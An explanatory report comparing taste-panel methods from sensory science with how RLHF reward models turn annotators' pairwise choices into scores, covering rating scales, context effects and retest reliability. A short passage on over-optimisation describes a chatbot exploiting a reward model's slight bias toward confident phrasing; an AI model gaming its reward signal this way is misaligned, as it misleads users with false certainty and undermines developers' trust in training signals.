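# Do Reward Models Learn Stable Preferences? Changing Tastes and the Methods of Sensory Science

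## How taste panels and reward models turn reactions into scores

Sensory science is the study of how people perceive and like foods and other products. In a paired preference test, one of its basic methods, a person sips from two cups labelled only with code numbers and says which they prefer. Companies that build AI chatbots gather judgements in much the same way. An annotator, a person paid to judge AI outputs, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The company uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that gives any answer a numerical score. It then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

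A person's choice between two drinks can shift with the order of the cups, the wording of the question and the number of times the person has had the drink before. Sensory scientists have spent some seventy years measuring such shifts and designing tests that account for them. In RLHF, the annotator usually judges once, after a brief look, and it is an open question whether the resulting score reflects a lasting preference or a momentary reaction.

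### Taste panels and their precautions

Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, sorts sensory tests by whether a company wants to know if people can tell two products apart, how the products differ, or if consumers like them. A trained panel describes how the products differ. Its members are screened for normal taste and smell, learn a shared vocabulary and practise until they can reproduce their own ratings. Miller, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *American Meat Science Association Research Guidelines*, estimate that training a new panel takes two to six months. A consumer panel rates how much its members like the products. They need no training, but they must regularly use the kind of product being tested, and a study usually needs 100 or more of them because people's likes vary so much.

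Sensory scientists keep analytical work strictly apart from measuring what people like. Ares and Varela list sharper senses, more reliable answers and better value for money as the usual reasons for giving analytical work to trained assessors. Lawless regards these assessors as measuring instruments and says nobody should ask them whether they like the product. Training also makes them far more critical than ordinary buyers, so their likes may not represent anyone else's.

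Annotators fall somewhere between trained panellists and consumers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, report that companies generally give annotators detailed instructions on which styles or values to favour. This is closer to how one treats a trained panel, but annotators then judge which response is better, as consumers would. Lambert and colleagues ask whether these workers follow the instructions or their own values, which the label alone does not show.

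Most precautions in a taste test target a specific error. Researchers label each product with a random three-digit number so that the brand and sales pitch cannot influence the taster's judgement. Miller and colleagues advise against codes in alphabetical or numerical order, which could suggest a ranking. Separate booths stop tasters from influencing one another. Serving equal portions at the same temperature keeps tasters from reacting to differences unrelated to the recipe.

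Rotating the serving order deals with two sources of error. People may favour whichever sample comes first, and each sample can affect how they perceive the next. Miller and colleagues therefore want every sample to appear in every position equally often, and to come before and after every other sample equally often. For six samples, both conditions can be met with six serving orders arranged in a grid called a Williams square. Rotation spreads the bias evenly over the samples so that it cancels in the average, although each person's answers remain biased. A developer can do the same for position on the screen by showing each pair of chatbot answers in random order.

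Tasters rinse with water and eat an unsalted cracker between samples to clear the last flavour and slow fatigue. Some residues need other cleansers, such as nonfat ricotta after spicy food or apple slices after fat. Even with these, Miller and colleagues suggest giving consumers only five or six unseasoned meat samples an hour, or two to five highly seasoned ones. Reading one example may also affect how a person judges the next. Lambert and colleagues point out that preferences can shift while a worker labels many examples in a row, although reward model training treats the labels as independent.

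Sensory scientists can test products in a central location or at home. In a central-location test, people come to a laboratory or hall where staff control the cooking, portions, lighting and noise. This removes unwanted variation, but it also removes the family, the kitchen and the rest of the meal, which are part of normal use. In a home-use test, people prepare the product themselves, often use it for an extended period, and usually answer the questions at the end. The results vary more, but they come from something like normal use. Annotation resembles a central-location test because a worker at a screen judges an answer, often to somebody else's request, and then moves on to the next pair without having to act on the answer.

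### From pairs of answers to a trained chatbot

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a basic procedure that starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers then collect preference data by having the model write two or more answers to each of a large set of prompts and asking annotators to choose between them. They usually store each comparison as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, often without recording how much better the chosen answer was.

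With these data the developers fit the reward model. They usually take a language model and add a small output layer, so that a prompt and an answer go in and a single number comes out. The number has to account for the annotators' choices, and the standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the chance that a judge picks A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

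When the scores are equal, e^0 is 1 and the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. When A is ahead by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The chance depends only on the gap, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same chance as scores of 1 and 0.

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scored 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if they scored the same, and 1.31 if the chosen answer scored 1 point lower. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose A over B, the total penalty is smallest when A scores about 1 point above B. Fitting thus converts a share of votes into a difference between scores. Few pairs get close to 100 votes, so in practice the model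 has to combine evidence from similar answers.

In the last step, developers train the chatbot using the reward model. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats many times without an annotator. Developers usually add a penalty for letting the chatbot stray too far from the starting model.

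Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a variant without a separate reward model. Developers train the chatbot directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but the score is now a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the chatbot in training divided by its probability under the starting model. The score rises as the answer becomes more probable. Any doubt about fixed scores therefore applies to DPO as well.

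### One score for everyone, at all times

In the Bradley-Terry model, each item has a latent strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. A standard reward model computes that strength from the prompt and the answer. The formula has no term for the judge, the day, the other answers on the screen or the number of similar answers the judge has already seen. This report examines the assumption that one fixed score per output underlies everyone's choices at all times.

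Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which is a weaker claim than saying that such scores exist. Lambert and colleagues count two parts of the assumption among the presumptions of RLHF, which practitioners take for granted without a supporting theory. One is that a reward function remains a good target even though preferences shift with time and context. The other is that a single model can represent many people by aggregating their preferences.

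Pooling votes can hide strong disagreement. If half the annotators favour A by 2 points and the other half favour B by 2 points, each will pick their favourite 88% of the time. But the pooled votes split evenly, so the fitted gap is 0, just as if nobody had a preference. Lawless warns that a mean rating in a taste test can likewise hide one group that likes a product strongly and another that dislikes it strongly. A sensory scientist can find the two groups by looking at how the ratings spread, but this isn't possible with a set of single choices and no record of who made them. Testing whether scores hold over time is harder still, because the same people have to come back.

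### Liking, preference and wanting

The kind of attitude a score measures also matters. Liking is the pleasure a thing gives when a person experiences it, preference is the ranking of one thing above another, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue an experience. A person might try two instant coffees and rate the first "dislike moderately" and the second "dislike very much". They have a low liking for both but clearly prefer the first. The next morning they are tired, badly want a cup and have only the first coffee in the house, so they make one and enjoy it no more than before. Their wanting has increased without any change in their liking.

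Consumer tests measure liking by asking people to rate each product on a scale, and preference by asking them to choose between products. An annotator's choice between two answers records only preference. If both answers are bad, the less bad one still gets the higher score, and the label does not show that the annotator would have rejected both. Wanting is more likely to show in behaviour, such as how long people stay on a page or whether they close the tab. Lambert and colleagues mention such signals as possible stand-ins for preferences, but worry that developers may use them without examining how the measurements interact with the system's later training and use.

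### Why the same person may answer differently next time

If a taster picks cup 482 over cup 317 on Monday and reverses the choice on Friday, the reversal could be random error. People get distracted, and similar drinks are hard to tell apart, so a taster whose preference hasn't changed will sometimes name the wrong cup. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this. When two items' scores differ by 1, the lower-scoring item wins 27% of the time, and two independent answers from the same person disagree about 39% of the time. Collecting more judgements solves the problem because the errors average out.

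Random error also limits how accurately any reward model can predict people's choices. A model that had learned the true scores exactly would still predict only 73% of the choices between items one point apart. Lambert and colleagues cite papers from 2020 to 2022 in which reward models agreed with people roughly 60 to 75% of the time. Random error alone could produce figures like these, but so could the other causes of a changed answer.

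Perhaps the context was different, and on Friday the taster had just finished something very sweet. A context effect is a change in the judgement of an unchanged item, caused by the other items or the setting. Lim (2011), in *Hedonic scaling*, explains that context can change either the sensation or the way a person turns the same sensation into an answer. Lim describes experiments in which people heard two pairs of tones and chose the pair with the larger difference in loudness. Their choices depended on the range of tones from which the experimenters had drawn the pairs. Nobody had given a numerical rating, so habits in using numbers could not explain the result, and the experimenters suspected that the sensation itself had changed. It is less clear whether liking works this way, but the difference matters for training. If only the answer shifted, the test has a flaw that somebody should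 correct, but if the experience shifted, the judgement was right for that setting and may be right again for a user in a similar one.

The taster's preference may also have changed. By Friday, the taster may have grown tired of the winning product after drinking it every day, or acquired a taste for the other. Restoring Monday's exact conditions would then not reproduce Monday's answer. Collecting a thousand more judgements on Monday would have reduced random error, but it would not have accounted for this change.

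The taster may also have had no preference and chosen only because the test required it. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. According to Lawless, most sensory practitioners avoid a "no preference" option because it complicates the analysis. When a test does include one, analysts may discard those votes or split them equally between the products. Without that option, a single answer doesn't show whether the taster had a preference. If indifferent people guess at random, the fitted gap is close to 0 and the guesses do little harm. But if they all rely on the same cue, such as the length of an answer, the gap is not 0 and the reward model learns the cue.

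A single reversal looks the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires repeated judgements from the same people and a record of the conditions for each judgement.

### Where the comparison is weak

A consumer can't be wrong to like an oversalted soup, but an annotator who prefers a chatbot's answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine has made a mistake, even if colleagues agree and the preference never changes. Developers now rely less on annotators to judge whether some kinds of answers are correct. Lambert describes a separate kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. He describes preference training as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify. This leaves annotators with judgments that are closer to taste, though many answers mix style with claims that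 no program can check.

The other weak point is how hard developers optimise against the score. A food company tests only a handful of recipes and makes one. If tasters have a slight bias worth 0.3 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, about 57 of 100 will pick the favoured sample. The usual significance test, which Lawless gives, requires 100 tasters to split at least 60 to 40 before the company can conclude that a preference exists, so the company would probably ignore the result. If a reward model has the same bias towards confident phrasing, every confident answer scores 0.3 higher than it otherwise would, and training moves the chatbot towards that phrasing for as long as it runs. The chatbot may end up sounding sure of everything even though the annotators only slightly preferred it. Lambert and colleagues note that over-optimisation of reward models is a known problem, in which the chatbot's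 text keeps shifting after the score has stopped rising.

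## What rating scales measure and how well answers repeat

The Bradley-Terry model is fitted to comparisons of two items at a time. In 1947 the US Army's food laboratory, the Quartermaster Food and Container Institute, began work on a way to measure liking without such comparisons, because they were too cumbersome. Comparing each of seven foods with every other takes 21 pairs, or 42 tastings, while rating them one by one takes seven. The work led to the nine-point hedonic scale, which became the most widely used measure of how much consumers like a food.

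### The nine-point scale

On the nine-point hedonic scale, a taster picks one of nine phrases, from "dislike extremely" through "neither like nor dislike" to "like extremely", and the researcher records the answer as a number from 1 to 9. According to Lim, the scale's developers compared versions with different lengths and wordings in 1949, and kept the one that gave the most reliable answers and best separated the foods. It made little difference whether the scale ran across the page or down it, or whether it began with the likes or the dislikes. The developers introduced the scale in 1952, and industry, government and universities soon adopted it. Peryam and Pilgrim, who worked on it, later wrote that it was perhaps "too immediately successful", because its success stopped them from making the refinements they had planned.

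The rating scale's labels needed some refinement. In 1951 the Psychometric Laboratory at the University of Chicago began to study how much liking or disliking each phrase expressed. Jones, Peryam and Thurstone published the results in 1955. They found that the psychological distances between neighbouring phrases were unequal. Later studies confirmed this, but researchers went on numbering the phrases 1 to 9.

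Whether the spacing matters depends on what researchers do with the numbers. In 1951, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much information their numbers carry. The numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order, so ranking three juices 1, 2 and 3 conveys no more than ranking them 1, 2 and 50. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a 4-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a 2-kilogram one.

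Because its steps are unequal, the nine-point scale is strictly ordinal. Researchers still average the ratings and use statistical tests that assume equal steps, because these tests detect smaller differences. Lim calls this practice common but mathematically inappropriate, and it can rank two products in the wrong order. Suppose three tasters give one soup 9, 9 and 4, and another soup 8, 8 and 7. The second soup has the higher mean, 7.7 against 7.3. But if the step from "like very much" to "like extremely" is twice as large as the others, each 9 should count as 10, and the first soup has the higher mean, 8.0 against 7.7.

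Tasters also avoid the ends of the scale. Someone who gives the first sample a 9 can't rate a later one higher, so many people save the 9. In practice, tasters use only about seven of the nine categories, three of them for degrees of liking. Two excellent products may both get an 8 even if the taster clearly prefers one. Ratings also depend on the other samples in the test, since people tend to spread their answers across the scale.

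Comparing a 7 from one person with a 7 from another is harder still. Each person judges "like moderately" against their own experience of food, which may be more intense for some people than for others. In *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale with the Hedonic 9-Point Scale*, Snyder, Bartoshuk and colleagues (2014) had 200 people rate foods from memory, including their favourite and least favourite, and foods they tasted during the study. They also rated the strength of bitter, sweet, salty and sour samples. Those who experienced the most intense tastes, known as supertasters, had stronger feelings about their favourite and least favourite foods. On the nine-point scale, however, people matched the extreme labels closely to their own strongest likes and dislikes in food. A supertaster and an ordinary taster could therefore both choose "like extremely" for a favourite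 dish while getting different amounts of pleasure from it.

### Labelled magnitude scales

To compare supertasters with other people, Snyder and colleagues needed a scale whose end points did not depend on food. Such scales grew out of magnitude estimation, which Stevens promoted in the 1950s. A person assigns any number to the first sensation, then a number twice as large to one that feels twice as strong. For liking, positive numbers stand for likes and negative numbers for dislikes, so +100 means four times as much liking as +25. The method measures ratios, but each person chooses their own unit. Untrained people also find it difficult and tend to use round numbers such as 5, 10 and 20.

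Labelled magnitude scales don't require tasters to do arithmetic. Tasters mark any point on a line that has phrases beside it. The developers decide where to place the phrases by first asking people to rate the meaning of each one by magnitude estimation. Schutz and Cardello had people rate 44 phrases this way for the labelled affective magnitude scale, published in 2001. They also added "greatest imaginable like" and "greatest imaginable dislike" at the ends, leaving room beyond "like extremely". In 2009 Lim and two co-workers published the labelled hedonic scale, which places "like very much" at about 44 on a line from −100 to 100. That is less than halfway from neutral to the top, whereas on the nine-point scale the same phrase is one step from the top.

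The hedonic general labelled magnitude scale, which Snyder and colleagues tested, runs from the strongest disliking to the strongest liking of any kind that a person can imagine. When the researchers asked participants which experiences they had in mind for the two ends, the answers were not about food. This removes one source of error, because a supertaster's most intense meal no longer sets the top of the scale. But comparing people's ratings still assumes that the best imaginable experience is about equally good for everyone, which nobody can check directly.

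The new scales have done better than the old one at some tasks and about as well at others. Snyder and colleagues found that the two types were similarly good at detecting which foods the same person liked more, but preferred the labelled scale for comparing groups. Lim reports that the labelled hedonic scale separated samples slightly better than the nine-point scale and left much more room for extreme ratings. Its distant end points can squeeze the ratings of ordinary foods into a narrower range, as some researchers had feared, but the ratings also vary less between tasters, so the scale still distinguishes foods almost as well.

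Many tasters treat the line as a set of categories instead of marking anywhere along it. Cardello and colleagues found in 2008 that 50 of 100 tasters at one site, and 65 of 100 at another, marked only the points beside the phrases. Lim saw the same habit in people used to the nine-point scale, but not in people who had received proper instructions. A company that only wants to find the best of five recipes gains little from changing scales.

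### What a Bradley-Terry score permits

A reward model gets its scores from choices, so it avoids the problem of interpreting a rating of 7. Measuring through choices is older than the Army's scale. Gustav Fechner, who founded the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations, argued in 1860 that researchers should measure a sensation through the errors people make when telling stimuli apart. Louis Thurstone built statistical models on a similar idea in 1927. Lim calls this indirect scaling because the unit comes from how much the choices vary. The Bradley-Terry model takes a similar approach.

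If the model's assumptions hold, its scores form an interval scale, so the differences between them can be compared. The scores have no meaningful zero because the model's predictions depend only on the gaps between them. A developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction, because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. If a poem scores 4 and a recipe written for another request scores 2, we can't conclude from the labels that people liked the poem more. There is also no score at which an answer becomes good enough. A developer could ask annotators directly whether an answer is good enough, but that would bring back the problems of rating scales.

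The scores also can't be compared between people, because they mix how strongly a person prefers an answer with how consistently they choose it. Suppose Anna chooses answer A over answer B 95% of the time, while Ben does so 73% of the time. If we fit a model to each person separately, A scores about 3 points above B for Anna and about 1 point above B for Ben. We can't tell from their choices alone whether Anna likes A much more than B, or has the same mild preference as Ben and reads more carefully.

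Some developers ask people directly how strongly they prefer one answer to another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers on a five-point scale, with "much better" and "slightly better" on each side and "about the same" in the middle. This scale records more than which answer people chose, but its labels are again ordinal. They don't specify whether "much better" means a preference two or five times as strong as "slightly better".

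### When ratings and choices disagree

If ratings and choices measured the same thing without error, people would choose the drink they had just rated highest. Levy and Köster (1999) tested this in two experiments in *The relevance of initial hedonic judgements*. In one, people judged three soft drinks in the laboratory, and between sessions each group drank one of the three at home. In the other, people repeatedly judged three spirits at home. Each time, they rated the drinks and then chose among them.

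Levy and Köster observed considerable preference change within sessions. Choices also shifted over successive sessions, but the ratings showed no clear trend, so a company that had looked only at the ratings would have missed the shift.

One possible reason is that ratings are coarse. A person can go from slightly preferring one drink to slightly preferring another while giving both a 7 throughout. Lim notes that forced choices generally pick up smaller differences than direct ratings do. But a choice may also reflect something other than liking, and Levy and Köster include the wish for variety among the factors that might explain their results. Someone who picks a different drink for a change may still like the first one best. A company that wants to predict the next purchase may do better with choices, though a rating may be closer to how pleasant the drink was.

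*On the consistency of liking scores* (2004) reports a study in which people in France and Germany rated seven samples of orange juice one at a time. Three samples were hidden repeats of the same juice, and the other four were that juice with small amounts of chemicals added. Each person then chose between the plain juice and whichever altered juice they had rated furthest from it. The researchers checked whether people rated the same juice alike and whether their later choices followed their ratings. French adults tended to be less consistent than German adults, but the pattern was reversed among children. If annotators differ in the same way, some groups' labels will contain more noise than others', even with the same instructions. Researchers can't detect this in a dataset of single choices, because it has no repeated items or ratings.

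### Preferences between identical things

Identical samples are a useful check because any stated difference must come from the person or the test. In the best-known example, Nisbett and Wilson had set out to study how scent affected people's judgments of clothing, but scent made no difference and they noticed an effect of position. Posing as consumer researchers, they showed 52 passersby a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality.

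From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, according to figures from a later paper by Nisbett and Wilson, cited in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. When Nisbett and Wilson asked people for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. The choice question also presupposed that one pair was better, so people who saw no difference had little reason to say so.

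The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to these figures, scores the right-most stockings 1.2 points above the left-most, which is ln(40/12). We would expect the same gap if 77% of people preferred one product to another in a direct comparison. The score depends only on the votes, so it can't show that the products were the same.

The favoured position varies by setting. In a Japanese cafeteria, Nakajima and colleagues estimated that diners took an average of 129 pairs of chopsticks from the right-hand bin, 86 from the middle and 66 from the left. An earlier study in Californian supermarkets found that shoppers favoured the middle of three rows of the same product, and a repetition of the stocking experiment gave mixed results. One laboratory experiment suggests that the favoured position depends on which hand people use. The experimenters put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant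 so that they would pick up goods with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of items from the right-most row, and those using their left hand took 63% from the left-most. People who take the nearest chopsticks are not claiming that those are better, so these results are weaker evidence about stated preferences than the stocking experiment is.

Showing chatbot answers in random order controls for the effect of position, but not for cues in the answers themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fitted a model to people's clear preferences, and the two strongest predictors were how many more headings an answer had than the other answer and how much longer it was. Any preference among identical stockings has to be spurious, but a longer answer with more headings may be more useful, so the choice alone cannot show whether the annotator valued the extra content or relied on an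 easy cue.

### How an unreliable panel gives a reliable average

In *TASTEBENCH*, Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues (2026) measured how far ordinary tasters agree, to judge how well AI models predict taste-test results. Their data cover 215 plant-based meat and dairy products in 24 categories, each product with at least 100 ratings. Untrained consumers tried some of the products in a category over two sessions on separate days. The benchmark uses their ratings of how similar each product was to its animal-based counterpart, not how much they liked it.

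For pairs of products that the same person had rated, the researchers checked whether that person's ratings put the two in the same order as everyone else's average ratings. Guessing would match the average order on 50% of pairs. The median among 627 tasters was 65%, and the middle half ranged from 50% to 75%. Two individual tasters agreed on the order only 54.7% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.077.

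The panel's average was much steadier. Its split-half reliability, which measures how closely the results from two halves of the panel match, was 0.825, although the individual tasters barely agreed.

Averaging explains the difference. Suppose one plant-based cheese really is closer to cheddar than another by an average of 0.3 points, and individual tasters' differences are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single taster then puts the closer cheese first only about 56% of the time. The mean of 100 tasters has a standard error of 2 / √100, or 0.2 points, because individual errors partly cancel. The shared 0.3-point difference remains, so the mean puts the closer cheese first about 93% of the time.

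The Spearman-Brown formula from test theory gives the reliability of an average. If a single rating has reliability r, the mean of n ratings has reliability

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If we take the alpha of 0.077 as a rough value for r, the result is 0.45 for ten ratings, 0.81 for 50 and 0.89 for 100. The figure can therefore be very low for individuals and high for the panel.

A reliable average means that another group of similar people would probably rank the products similarly. It does not mean that the tasters agree with each other, or that each would give the same rating again. Disagreement among tasters could come from people with different but steady standards, or from people whose own ratings vary from day to day. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that most tasters share, such as favouring whichever product is on the right, so the average from a panel of a thousand would reliably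 show that bias.

A reward model trained on many people's choices is more like the panel than like a single taster. Developers therefore need to decide whether to test it against individual choices or a group average. The best AI model in TasteBench ranked 66.1% of the pairs in the same order as the panel, slightly better than the median taster on the same pairs. This result is weak evidence of how well the model would predict any one person's ratings.

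### Asking the same person again

To find out whether a person's ratings are stable, researchers have to collect them more than once. In *Consistency of liking and appropriateness ratings and their relation to consumption*, Lähteenmäki and Tuorila (1995) had 40 people rate three brands of vanilla ice cream over five weeks, after their usual lunch. In some sessions people tasted all three side by side, and in others they ate as much as they wanted of one brand before rating it. The correlations between first and repeated ratings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the repeated ones exactly.

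In the side-by-side sessions, only 48% of the repeated ratings came within one point of the original on a nine-point scale. Random answers would have come that close 31% of the time if spread evenly over all nine points, and 39% if spread over seven. After people had eaten freely, 63% of the repeated ratings came within one point. All three samples were vanilla ice cream, so the differences between brands may have been too small for people to rate consistently.

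Low repeatability also occurs in tasks that don't measure liking. In projective mapping, consumers arrange samples on a sheet so that similar ones lie close together. *Assessment of global and individual reproducibility of projective mapping with consumers* compared two sessions by the same people in each of six studies and found that individual reproducibility tended to be low. Some of the inconsistency in liking may therefore come from difficulty perceiving and remembering the samples, rather than from changes in what people like.

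However, people's preferences do change, and a test can itself change them. Besides the wish for variety, Levy and Köster name the product's novelty and complexity and the person's state as possible causes. They also discuss how hard it is to develop methods for measuring changing preferences. Köster later analyzed this problem conceptually in *Repeatability in hedonic sensory measurement* (2003).

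Low repeatability doesn't always mean that a taste test is faulty. A taster may be hungrier the second time, or more familiar with the sample, and if their liking has changed as a result, an accurate test should give a different answer. A stone, by contrast, stays the same between weighings, so different results mean the balance is at fault. High repeatability can also mislead, because people who remember their earlier answer may repeat it to appear consistent.

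### A three-day retest of AI preference labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small retest. Participants compared two chatbot answers to one of their own earlier queries. The same AI model had written both answers, one with stored information about the person and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. Two judgments counted as agreeing if the person favoured the same answer both times, even if the strength of the preference had changed.

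They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. This looks low, but it does not require anyone to have changed their mind. Suppose a person has a steady leaning towards one answer in every pair and chooses it 80% of the time. The chance of choosing it on both occasions is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance of choosing the other answer both times is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The total is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

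A person with an unchanging 80/20 leaning therefore agrees with themselves 68% of the time, exactly as in the retest. In general, a steady leaning of p gives retest agreement of p² + (1 − p)². The results for strong and slight preferences correspond to different leanings:

| First judgement | Same answer favoured again | Retest agreement | Steady leaning that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71/29 |
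| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85/15 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80/20 |

The calculation leaves out the option "about the same", which people could choose on the second occasion, but including it changes the numbers only slightly. Someone who picks their favourite 77% of the time, the other answer 13% and "about the same" 10% would also repeat an initial choice between the two answers about 68% of the time.

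People repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, as one would expect if stated strength reflects how consistently they choose. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the leanings in the table correspond to gaps of about 0.9 points for "slightly better" and 1.7 for "much better". But with so few comparisons, the difference in agreement of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, even if all the comparisons are independent. They may not be, because they come from only ten people. For the same reason, the overall 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way.

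Because the slight preferences were less consistent, the developers kept only the "much better" judgements for building and testing their reward model. This removed noise, but also many cases of weak preference. The finished model predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement. A model can exceed retest agreement. For people with a steady 85/15 leaning, a model that always named their favourite would be right 85% of the time. It would predict their choices better than their own earlier answers do, because those answers are sometimes the less usual ones.

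People could also produce the same 68% in different ways. They might have fixed preferences on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, matching their earlier answers by luck half the time. Or they might have a firm preference every time but change their minds about 32% of the pairs within three days. Low retest agreement alone therefore cannot establish that a preference has changed.

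Having people judge the same pairs many times could help distinguish a steady leaning from a mixture of firm views and guesses. A steady leaning would produce splits of roughly 80/20 on every pair, while a mixture would produce some unanimous pairs and some even splits. Varying the delay between repeats would help detect lasting change. Agreement should fall as the delay grows if preferences are drifting, whereas independent random errors should lower it by the same amount after an hour, three days or three months. The shortest delays need care because people may still remember what they chose.

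## How the other items in a test change a judgement

People tend to like an item less when they try it with better ones, and more when they try it with worse ones. Sensory scientists call this hedonic contrast, and Gustav Fechner described it in the nineteenth century. Someone who tastes an orange juice among poor juices and later among excellent ones may rate it lower the second time, without any lasting change in what they like.

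### Contrast depends on what people compare

Contrast is stronger between items that people regard as the same kind of thing. Lim describes experiments by the psychologist Debra Zellner and colleagues in which people rated diluted and full-strength fruit juices. The researchers told some participants that all the drinks were fruit juices, and told others that only the full-strength ones were and that the diluted ones were "commercial drinks". Both groups tasted the same samples, but those who thought everything was fruit juice gave the diluted drinks lower ratings.

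The same set of samples can also shift one person's ratings but not another's, because people categorize the samples differently. In *Protection for the good*, Zellner, Kern and Parker surveyed people about gourmet and ordinary coffee and found much less contrast among those who saw the two as different categories. In *The categorization effect in hedonic contrast*, Rota and Zellner compared experts with novices. Both groups rated fairly neutral orchids lower after seeing attractive ones. In another comparison, the novices still showed this effect but the experts did not, because they divide flowers into finer categories.

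Contrast can also weaken preferences. Zellner, Mattingly and Parker found in *Categorization reduces the effect of context* that people had weaker preferences among moderately pleasant items after trying something they liked better. If annotators' choices weakened in the same way, a 73% majority for one answer might fall to 62%. Most annotators would still prefer that answer, but the gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores would shrink from 1 point to 0.5.

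### Range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a formula in 1965 for how a rating depends on the rest of the set. According to his range-frequency theory, people compromise between two habits. They divide the range from the lowest item to the highest into equal parts, and they try to use every part of the scale equally often. The formula is

judgement = w × range position + (1 − w) × rank position

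The range position is (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest), which is how far the item lies between the lowest and highest values. The rank position is (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1), with ranks counted from the bottom. Both run from 0 to 1. The weight w is how much the range position counts, and researchers often estimate it at about 0.5.

Suppose an item with a value of 5 appears in two sets of six items, and w is 0.5. We convert the judgement to a rating on a nine-point scale by multiplying it by 8 and adding 1.

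| Values in the set | Range position of the 5 | Rank position of the 5 | Judgement | Nine-point rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.65 | 6.2 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.35 | 3.8 |

Both sets run from 1 to 9, so the item has the same position in the range. Its ratings differ by 2.4 points only because it ranks above four other items in the first set and above one in the second.

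The formula also accounts for the weaker preferences that Zellner and colleagues found. In a set that runs from 1 to 5, items with values of 4 and 5 are a quarter of the range apart. Adding an item with a value of 9 leaves those two items only an eighth of the range apart, so their ratings move closer together.

A finer scale does not reliably solve the problem. Parducci found smaller effects when people had more categories, which suggests that a continuous line might remove them. Schifferstein and Frijters (1992), in *Contextual and sequential effects on judgments of sweetness intensity*, tested this with 24 people and five sugar solutions. In one group, 11 of every 25 samples were the weakest solution and one was the strongest, and in the other group these numbers were reversed. People who mostly tasted weak solutions rated the same solution as sweeter than the other group did, and the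 effect was similar on a line and on a seven-point scale. The effect appeared even though everyone had tasted plain water and a very sweet solution as references for the ends of the scale.

### Whether the experience changes or only the rating

A person who rates a juice lower after tasting better ones may have enjoyed it less, or may only have used the scale more strictly. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, separated these possibilities for a simple visual judgement. Students rated the darkness of squares containing dots. Six squares were the same for everyone, but the other five had few dots for some students and many for others. The ratings of the six shared squares depended on the other five, as range-frequency theory predicts.

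In a second experiment, students saw two squares at a time and judged how much they differed in darkness. If the set had changed how dark each square looked, it should also have changed which pairs seemed to differ most. The ratings from the first experiment did not predict the order of these differences, and the darkness values underlying the judgements seemed not to depend on the set. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that the set had changed how students turned their impressions into numbers.

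When students compared the darkness of a square with the size of a circle, however, the other squares did affect the underlying values. This is probably because darkness and size have no common unit, so people compare how dark a square is for its set with how large a circle is for its set. Annotators make a similar comparison when one answer is friendlier and the other more thorough. If they judge friendliness and thoroughness relative to the answers they have recently seen, those answers could change their choice.

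Evidence also suggests that earlier samples can change the sensation itself. Green and Lim found in 2009 that people who had been tested with barely detectable tastes later rated stronger tastes as more intense, even after several days. Their ratings of imagined tastes, such as the bitterness of celery, did not change. If people had only started using the numbers differently, those ratings should have changed too.

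### When the best-liked item changes

If the set of items in a test only changes how people use the rating scale, it should not affect their choices. In range-frequency theory, the higher-valued of two items always has a higher position in the range and a higher rank. Its rating may rise or fall with the set, but it stays above the other item's rating. A person choosing between the two would still pick the same one, so a reward model trained on choices would not be affected by these changes in ratings.

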